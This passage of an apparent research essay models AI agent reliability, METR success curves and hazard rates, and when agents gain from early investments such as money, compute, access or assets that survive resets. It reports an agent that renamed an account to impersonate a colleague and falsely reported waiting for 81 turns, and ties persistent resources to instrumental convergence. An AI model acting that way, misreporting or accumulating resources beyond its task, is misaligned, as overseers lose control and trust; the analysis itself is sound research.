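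A separately trained checker can do better, though again unevenly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose the best of several candidate runs. It raised the success rate on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, removing almost half of the failures. On the bioinformatics tasks of BixBench, where the agents had the most room to improve, it raised the rate only from 50.1 to 53.2 percent. A less reliable agent has more to gain from an error-reducing investment only if the investment works on the errors that agent makes.

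### Case 4: an asset that survives a failed run

After a task fails, a later attempt may still be able to use a script the agent saved, an account it opened or money it moved. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. If the agent has only one attempt, an investment with a fixed cost must return five times that cost to break even. If the asset stays usable for eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds and yields the benefit is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent, and the required return falls to about 1.2 times the cost.

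Reliability makes little difference when the asset lasts for many attempts. Raising the success rate from 20 to 90 percent lowers the required return from 5 to 1.1 in a single run, but only from 1.2 to 1.0 over eight independent attempts. The investment in Case 1, which cost 0.3 for a benefit of 0.5, becomes worthwhile for the less reliable agent once the asset lasts for three attempts.

This assumes that the agent cares about later attempts. An agent that cares only about the reward for its current run gains nothing from what it leaves behind. Whether training produces such an agent depends partly on how developers assign reward across attempts. A user who restarts the agent until it finishes a project has set a goal that spans several runs. But even an agent that cares only about its current run can use what earlier runs left. If an earlier run saved working credentials in its notes, for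 example, the next run can use them instead of acquiring its own.

#### What agents keep between runs

Agents in everyday use increasingly keep such notes. In September 2025, Anthropic announced a memory tool that lets its model Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists across conversations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude checks this directory before it starts a task. Anthropic has also described a set-up for long coding projects in which one agent breaks a specification into a task list and another implements the features one at a time, leaving files that provide context for the next session.

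The run that benefits may belong to a different agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can share and work on at the same time. Agents can also store more than notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a study of the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, includes agent-created scripts, templates and workflows among the things that last from one session to the next.

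*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, finds that five command-line agents for interactive work, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, keep memory across sessions. Five agents built for benchmarks, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, keep none and treat every task as independent. Failure rates measured on agents without memory come from runs that inherit nothing from earlier ones, so they could overstate how much unreliability discourages early investment by agents that keep memory.

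What an agent changes or acquires outside its own files can survive a reset. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name. Likewise, a supervisor who resets a failed agent doesn't automatically take back a machine the agent rented or an account it opened. It is unclear how often this matters, since almost none of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed changed anything in a shared or outside system.

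#### When attempts fail together

The 83 percent figure holds only if the attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all eight attempts always had the same outcome, the last seven would add nothing and the required return would go back to 5.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports a case with almost the same numbers as the example. A small coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, and 19.5 percent of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved about 82 percent of the tasks. It solved 35 percent and failed all eight attempts on the other 83 tasks. With these figures, the required return is about 2.8, and eight attempts are worth roughly as much as two independent ones.

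The shortfall also occurs in larger models. Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest model in Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, completed 39 percent of chains per attempt and 60 percent in at least one of eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 98 percent. How much a model's attempts at the same task agree varies between models. On the 25 banking tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), a Claude Opus model passed six tasks on all eight attempts, eight on none and the other 11 on some. A Gemini model never passed six of the tasks and passed the other 19 only some of the time, so retries would help it on more tasks.

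Differences in task difficulty are enough to produce this pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks from the same software project, one of which an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. The agent's average success rate across the two is 50 percent, and at that rate eight independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. At the harder task's rate of 10 percent, eight attempts would include a success only 57 percent of the time.

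A failed attempt may also make the next one less likely to succeed. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) models an agent that can still see the record of its failed attempt when it tries again. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and each attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁, the chance of success within *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹. If the first attempt has a 20 percent chance and each later one has, say, 5 percent, the chance of success within eight attempts is 44 percent, compared with 83 percent if every attempt had a 20 percent chance.

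Yang's evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three, when it would have been expected to solve 98.6 percent if the attempts were independent. Yang chooses *p*₁ to match that one shortfall, so the close fit doesn't test the model, and a group of very hard tasks would explain the shortfall equally well. Another agent in the paper started each attempt afresh, without seeing its earlier failures, and still reached only 49.5 percent over five attempts, when independence predicted 87 percent.

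Saved state can nevertheless carry a mistake forward along with the asset. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task brief, and restoring the agent to an earlier state would have repeated it. In 35, restoring it would have been enough. (A language model made these judgements, and no human annotator repeated them.)

Correlation between attempts matters less if the asset is useful for other tasks. Suppose Nguyen's agent made one attempt at each of eight randomly chosen tasks, instead of eight attempts at one task. Its chance of at least one success would again be close to 82 percent, or somewhat lower if several tasks came from the same code repository, since those tend to succeed or fail together. If every success brought the benefit again, the agent could expect to collect it about 1.6 times in eight attempts, however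 strongly their outcomes were correlated. Persistence therefore favours things that help with many tasks, such as money, computing power and general access, over a script that helps with only one. The thesis of instrumental convergence is about these same general resources.

### The four cases compared

The gains below are changes in expected reward from investing, for the same 100-step task.

| Case | Cost | Benefit | Gain at 99% per step | Gain at 99.9% per step | Effect of higher reliability |
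|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed cost | 0.3, even if the run fails | 0.5 on success | −0.12 | +0.15 | Turns a loss into a gain |
| 2. Extra steps | 10 steps | Saves 20 steps | +0.04 | +0.01 | Investing pays at both levels, but the gain shrinks |
| 3. Fewer errors | 10 steps | Halves the later error rate | +0.18 | +0.04 | The gain shrinks |
| 4. Surviving asset, eight independent attempts | 0.3, paid once | 0.5 on the first success | +0.19 | +0.20 | Almost none |
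| 4. Surviving asset, eight attempts with one shared outcome | 0.3, paid once | 0.5 on the first success | −0.12 | +0.15 | Turns a loss into a gain |

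## What success-rate curves reveal about failure during a task

The worked examples so far assume the same hazard at every step of a run. If failures instead cluster near the start, an agent that gets past the early steps will probably reach most later payoffs. If they cluster near the end, a benefit that arrives halfway through is fairly safe, but the final reward is not. Researchers have tried to infer how failures are distributed over a run from *success curves*, which plot an agent's success rate against how long tasks take humans. Their answer has changed twice since May 2025, and the latest work shows that the distribution can't be determined from the curves alone.

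### A constant hazard per human minute

In May 2025, Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

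The model's only free parameter is the half-life, which equals the 50 percent time horizon, so that horizon determines all the others. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *q* is ln *q*/ln 0.5 times its 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data. The exponential curve seemed to fit the agents' results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, though Ord did no formal statistical comparison.

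Ord took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them ruins the task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. This is the simple step-by-step model again, with human minutes in place of steps. If this model were right, the 50 percent horizon alone would determine the implicit discount. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 71 percent chance of getting through any part of a task that takes a human an hour, whether it came early or late.

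The human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined results from people of different ability.

### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

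In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The result persuaded Ord to withdraw his claim that the hazard rate is constant, which he did the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Hamilton used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It gives the chance of surviving to time *t* as exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where the scale *s* stretches or compresses the curve. The hazard is proportional to *t*ᵏ⁻¹, so the shape *k* determines how it changes over time. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out.

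Hamilton estimated that the shape was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. It was significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a simpler one. The shape had also changed little from older models to newer ones, which had improved mainly through a longer scale.

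The table compares success rates for curves that share the same 50 percent horizon. The last column uses a log-logistic curve, the type METR fits, with a slope of 0.8.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.37 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 58% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
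| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 16% |

With the human shape parameter of 0.37, the predicted success rate is 22 percent at 12 hours, which is eight times the human 50 percent horizon. This agrees with the result that the constant hazard rate could not explain.

If the hazard really falls during a task, the timing of an investment matters. Consider a task that an agent completes half the time. Under a constant hazard, the agent has a 71 percent chance of getting through each half, so an investment that takes half the task to pay off needs a return of 1.41 whenever the agent makes it. With a shape of 0.6, the chances are 63 percent for the first half and 79 percent for the second. The required return is then 1.58 for an investment made at the start and 1.27 for one made at the midpoint. (These figures measure progress in human time, and an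 agent's steps may not be spread evenly over it.)

### Where the fitted curves disagree

METR's log-logistic curve gives the success rate on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to Ord, Hamilton found that this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull.

Alexander Barry reached a similar conclusion in a research note for METR in March 2026. Barry fitted each curve with one family of related tasks left out, then checked how well it predicted the results on that family. The Weibull and METR's curve did about equally well, and a log-logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable choices of curve differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 percent horizon and 2 for the 80 percent horizon. The problem extends beyond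 METR's tasks. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential decay and METR's curve ranked models similarly and gave similar horizons.

The two curves differ much more at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but regards 99 percent horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them. Measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

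This twentyfold gap has little effect on the case for early investment. At the task length where the log-logistic curve predicts 99 percent success, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 and a 99 percent horizon twenty times shorter predicts about 94 percent, so the required return rises only from 1.01 to 1.06. The choice of curve matters much more for tasks far beyond the horizon. At eight times the 50 percent horizon, the required return is 256 under a constant hazard, about 11 under the Weibull curve in the table and about 6 under the log-logistic curve. An agent attempting very long tasks could therefore have some reason to invest early under the Weibull or log-logistic curve, but practically none under a constant hazard.

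An agent's failures on trivial tasks can also affect the estimate of how often it completes long ones. In one check, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper.

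### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Reading a hazard from these curves has a more basic problem. METR records whether each run succeeded, not when it failed, and the short and long tasks are different tasks. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original paper that some tasks might be harder per minute than others. If so, averaging them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it was constant in each task.

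Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 58 percent of one-hour tasks. Squaring this predicts 34 percent at two hours, but the average is 45 percent. The agent already fails most of the hard tasks at one hour, so most of its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where the hazard is low. The average success rate therefore falls more and more slowly, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

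Sozou made the general point in 1998, about people and animals waiting for rewards that might never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the argument. If the hazard λ is constant but unknown, the decision-maker should average the survival probability, exp(−λ*t*), over the possible hazards. When the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the average is

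∫ (1/*m*) exp(−λ/*m*) exp(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/(1 + *mt*).

This is the hyperbolic discount curve that psychologists have often observed, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains the curve using the example of a deal that might fall through. If the deal is still on after 80 months, the risk of it falling through was probably low all along, so it will probably still be on after 100.

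With a mean hazard of 1 percent per step, uncertainty about the hazard raises the average chance of surviving 50 steps only from 61 to 67 percent. Over 500 steps, it raises the chance from 0.7 to 17 percent, and the required return drops from 148 to 6. An agent that doesn't know its hazard therefore has more reason to make long-term investments than one that knows its hazard is exactly average.

Sozou's formula is the same as METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. A hazard that is constant within each task but varies between tasks could therefore produce exactly the kind of curve METR fits. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such hazards can produce every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Two published numbers are enough to check this condition, because the slope is at most 1 exactly when the 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of the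 50 percent horizon. The condition held for nine of the ten frontier models in the newer of METR's two data releases.

Zhao then allows the hazard to change within tasks. All tasks share a Weibull shape *k*, and each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by a constant factor. A log-logistic curve with slope β can arise from any *k* that is at least β. Similarly, a Weibull curve fitted to the average success rates can arise from any within-task shape at least as large as the fitted one. Hamilton's value of 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit on the within-task shape, so the hazard could fall, stay constant or rise within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

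### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, runs on the same task will tend to have the same outcome.

Suppose first that each task has a constant hazard λ and that repeated runs of the same task are independent. The chance of succeeding on both of two runs of a task of length *t* is then exp(−λ*t*) × exp(−λ*t*) = exp(−2λ*t*), which is also the chance of succeeding once on a task with the same hazard that is twice as long. If hazards have the same distribution at every task length, the equality also holds for averages over tasks. The share of one-hour tasks that an agent completes on both of two runs should therefore match its single-run success rate on two-hour tasks.

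Zhao shows that, for a general shape *k*, the matching length is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. The table applies this to the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. All three rows have the same single-run success rates.

| Hazard within each task | Shape *k* | Matching single-run length | Chance that two runs both succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times | 36% |
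| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times | 43% |

The estimated shape is larger when two runs of the same task both succeed more often. A larger shape requires greater differences between tasks to produce the same single-run curve, and those differences make the two runs more likely to have the same outcome.

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public data releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and overlap substantially. No model's 95 percent interval clearly indicated a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. The intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier models (those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes) in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer one. For GPT-5 in the newer release, the estimated shape was about 2.2 (interval about 1.3 to 3.8). Zhao also reports that a concurrent anonymous paper independently reanalysed METR's data and found shapes above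 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these counts suggest. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task and inflate the estimated shape. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five models in the older release still showed a rising hazard, but only three of the five that could be tested in the newer release did. When Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timed human attempts, the count fell to three of five in the older release and none of ten in the newer. Zhao did not correct the intervals for the many comparisons.

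If the hazard does rise within tasks, an early investment that yields its return partway through a run is safer than a constant hazard implies. With a shape of 2, an agent that completes a task half the time has an 84 percent chance of getting through the first half and then a 59 percent chance of getting through the second. The required return is 1.19 for an investment made at the start that yields at the midpoint, and 1.68 for one made at the midpoint that yields at the end. Hamilton's shapes imply the opposite pattern.

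### Whether long tasks begin like short ones

All these statements about hazards *within* a task depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that a task that takes a human eight hours begins like a shorter task, so its first hour is no harder than a one-hour task of the same underlying difficulty. This could easily be false, because an eight-hour programming task may start with a larger codebase and longer instructions, which make mistakes more likely from the first step.

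Results recorded only at the end of a task generally cannot show whether longer tasks are harder from the beginning or the hazard rises during each task, because success rates fall faster with length in either case. Zhao proves that whenever the results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can tell from them whether the assumption is true. The assumption failed in Zhao's step-by-step experiments, where two open models made more errors on the same opening steps when the task was longer.

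A shape parameter above 1 may therefore mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. Ord's inference from a falling curve to a falling hazard needs further evidence. Repeated runs alone do not establish a rising hazard either. Researchers would need to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, using tasks of different lengths that begin in similar ways.

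### How often runs on the same task agree

METR's data show how much failure depends on the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They grouped the runs by system and task, then counted the groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed. If the time a task takes humans determined the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60 percent of the groups should have been unanimous, but 83 percent were.

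The expected figure is already high because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given system. Near a system's 50 percent horizon, the time a task takes a human doesn't help predict whether the system will succeed, so repeated runs of a task should rarely all end the same way. Six independent runs with a 50 percent chance of success would do so only about 3 percent of the time. But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

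If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the remaining tasks, two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42 percent of the time. The figure would be 25 percent if all tasks were equally difficult and 50 percent if the task completely determined the outcome. By this rough measure, about two thirds of the variation in outcomes near the horizon comes from differences between tasks and one third from differences between runs on the same task.

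Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Estimated difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. If the hazard per human minute were constant, a 30-minute task would accumulate fifteen times as much hazard as a two-minute task. In this range, at least, human time is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a run involves.

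### Two meanings of an 80 percent horizon

The 80 percent horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes an 80 percent chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for its length from the same chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The two coincide at 50 percent, where easier and harder tasks balance, but differ at 80 percent because an easier task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80.

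In Moss's model, the difference is roughly tenfold or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated the 80 percent horizons that matter in practice.

Thomas Kwa and Barry of METR disagreed with Moss in the comments. They argued that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, so its estimate already reflects much of the difference between those tasks and is closer to the random-task horizon than to the typical-task one. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical-task horizon but still doubted that it measures the random-task one.

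Barry suspected that Moss's random-task horizons were too short because some of the human times are only estimates. In Moss's model, a task whose length was misestimated looks unusually easy or hard. Barry's model, which treated estimated and measured times separately, gave 80 percent horizons for recent systems that were about twice as long as METR's. The size of the gap therefore remains uncertain, though both sides agree that an 80 percent horizon should account for differences between tasks.

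An agent deciding whether to invest early should use the success rate for random tasks if it knows only the task's length. If it can tell that the task is of ordinary difficulty, it should use the typical rate instead, which may justify requiring a smaller return from the same investment.

### When the risk lies in the task

In this example, an agent faces tasks near its horizon in the proportions that METR reports for GPT-5, and we again assume that it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. It can make the investment from Case 1, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 whether or not the run succeeds and adds 0.5 if it does.

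| Type of task | Chance of success | Required return | Expected gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 100% | 1 | +0.20 |
| Mixed results | 50% | 2 | −0.05 |
| Always fails | 0% | No return is enough | −0.30 |
| Unknown to the agent | 50% on average | 2 | −0.05 |

An agent that can't tell the tasks apart should never make this investment, but one with the same success rate that can tell them apart should invest on the third of tasks it always completes. This brings an average gain of about 0.07 per task across all three types. Learning to recognise which tasks it can do would therefore give an agent an incentive to invest early even if it became no more reliable.

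The agent that can't recognise its tasks faces a *lump risk*, the chance that the whole task is beyond it. Unlike a constant hazard, a lump risk doesn't compound as more steps are added before a payoff. An agent capable of the task will probably complete the extra steps, and one that isn't would fail anyway.

The same reasoning applies to investments whose only downside is extra steps. Those steps do little harm on tasks the agent always completes. If the agent always fails a task, saving steps later helps little, and reducing random errors would not make it succeed. The most valuable investments for such tasks supply whatever the agent lacks, such as information or enough computing power.

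An agent that can't tell at the start whether a task is easy or hard may still learn this along the way. Suppose its hazard is 0.1 percent per step on half of all tasks and 5 percent on the other half. At the start, it has a 51 percent chance of surviving the next 50 steps, so an investment that matures after 50 steps must return about 1.9 times what the agent put in. If the agent survives those steps, the task is probably an easy one, and its chance of surviving another 50 rises to 89 percent. The required return on the same investment falls to about 1.1 times, although the task's hazard hasn't changed. This agent's incentive to invest is the same whether survival becomes more likely because hazards fall within tasks or because the hard tasks have already ended in failure.

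The agent benefits from this only if it knows it has not already failed. A passing test that covers the actual requirements would be good evidence of that. An agent that misread the requirements in the third hour without noticing would see the same apparent progress as one whose work was correct, so fifty more steps without a visible error would give it little basis for deciding whether to invest.

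## How errors build up and get corrected within one run

Several recent studies score an agent's individual steps. They measure separately how often the agent makes mistakes while its work is still correct and how often it makes them after something has gone wrong. Some also record how often it repairs the damage. A success rate for whole tasks combines these rates, but each affects the value of investing early differently.

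### Small improvements in step accuracy

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple step-by-step model to argue that scores on short tests can level off while the length of tasks that agents complete keeps growing exponentially. Raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99 percent increases the task length that an agent completes half the time from 34 steps to 69. Raising it from 99 to 99.5 percent, an improvement half as large, doubles that length again to 138. For an investment that takes 50 steps to pay off, these two improvements lower the required return from 2.7 to 1.7 and then to 1.3.

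To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must add its number to a running total. They ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 samples, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. Five of the seven were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they did only one of these, so the difficulty lay in looking up numbers while keeping the total up to date.

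Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall was not just the result of one early mistake carried forward.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Under the simple model, these results correspond to error rates of about 0.01 and 0.05 percent per step.

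### Errors that lead to more errors

The falling accuracy could come from the growing length of the record that the model reads, or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy even in the large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

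The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, and the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Reinforcement learning, which rewards solving the task instead of continuing the text, may also have helped.

Earlier mistakes can still hinder agents that reason, because a mistake in a real task may leave behind a broken file or a bad plan as well as misleading text. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning.

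Rahman and colleagues measured the pattern on a larger scale, in 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Of these runs, 1,851 were terminal tasks, 565 were software repairs and 102 were bioinformatics analyses. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and terminal runs also had a label for every step.

| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
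|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Many later errors result from earlier ones. For example, an agent with a false belief about a file may take several wrong steps because of it. Language models classified 58 percent of the errors in the first third of a run as fresh, but only 39 percent of those in the last third.

The table probably overstates how much one error causes the next, because it pools easy and hard tasks. A wrong step is more likely to come from a hard task, where the next step would have been more likely to be wrong anyway. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to much of the evidence they review. They exempt the experiment with rewritten records and a study that repeated runs with the same model and task. In that study, when a tool call departed from the usual solution path, the chance that the next call would too rose by 22.7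 percentage points. This effect is substantial, but smaller than the jump of 37 to 53 points in the pooled data.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, on four artificial tasks. The tasks were tracking account balances, following a variable through reassignments, applying a series of edits to a short text, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes.

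Agents tended to make their first mistake about a third of the way through and rarely recovered from it. The averages appear to include steps taken after that mistake, so most steps in the last third would come from agents that had already gone wrong. The fall from 0.58 to 0.44 is therefore weak evidence that an agent still on track becomes more likely to err as the run goes on.

Mittal's hidden-chain task is more informative, because it records how often agents reached the end of chains of different lengths. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87 percent of eight-step chains but only 13 percent of sixteen-step chains. A constant hazard would predict 76 percent for the longer ones. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. (Mittal nonetheless describes the general decline as geometric, and projects 42 percent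 success on eight-step tasks from an average step reliability of 0.61. A constant reliability of 0.61 would give 2 percent.)

### The same steps inside a longer task

The longer chains may have been harder from their first step. Zhao tested for this in four experiments and fixed the main analyses in advance. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the previous value by a number from one list and adds a number from the other, and every value is a single digit. Each 24-step problem is the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length.

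In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in runs correct on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
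| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Test of possible causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The opening steps, the numbers and the correct answers are identical, so the design isolates the effect of placing those steps in a longer problem.

The third experiment tested which aspect of a longer problem causes the drop. Giving Qwen3-8B longer lists while still asking for 24 values lowered its score by 11.5 points, although the lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. With the long lists in place, asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered the score by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points and the larger request lowered it by another 11.4. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B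 to write more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had trouble finding the right entry or lost its place in its own working.

The chance of failing also rose within the longer problems. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to the level of a 24-step problem. The fresh start shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could have helped.

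None of these tasks was agentic. The experiments tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic problem, and each run was a single written answer, produced without tools or feedback. They still show that performance on a short task can overstate how well a model will do on the same steps of a long one. Based on the pilot's figures, a benefit that arrives at step 24 requires a return of 1.15 in the short problem and 1.40 in the long one.

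### Whether correlated errors make long tasks harder

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that errors are positively correlated across steps, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They say this correlation increases the variance of outcomes, so they expect reliability to fall more than proportionally as tasks get longer.

A mixture of good and bad runs raises the average chance of a long run without mistakes, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does, so more variance doesn't imply a lower chance of success. Suppose half of the runs have 98 percent reliability per step and the other half have 100 percent. Average reliability on the first step is 99 percent. Errors are correlated within runs, yet 57 percent of 100-step runs contain no mistake, compared with 37 percent if every run had 99 percent reliability per step.

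When one error makes another more likely, more runs also finish without a mistake, provided the overall error rate stays the same. If the software-repair rates reported by Rahman and colleagues applied throughout a long run, about 4.8 percent of steps would be wrong. If errors were independent at that rate, 25 percent of 28-step runs, the average length for these tasks, would contain no mistake. With the measured clustering and a 3 percent chance of error on the first step, 43 percent would contain none.

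Holding the overall error rate fixed may seem artificial, since self-conditioning adds errors that would not otherwise occur. Two agents could instead have the same 1 percent chance of error per step while their work is correct, but different error rates after a mistake, with one staying at 1 percent and the other rising to 40 percent. Both would have a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, because the higher rate begins only after the first one. The second agent would do worse only on tasks where an agent can succeed despite a mistake, since it would have more damage to repair.

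Long tasks are harder than the simple model predicts when the hazard rises before any mistake has occurred, as in Zhao's arithmetic problems. This can happen even when errors aren't correlated.

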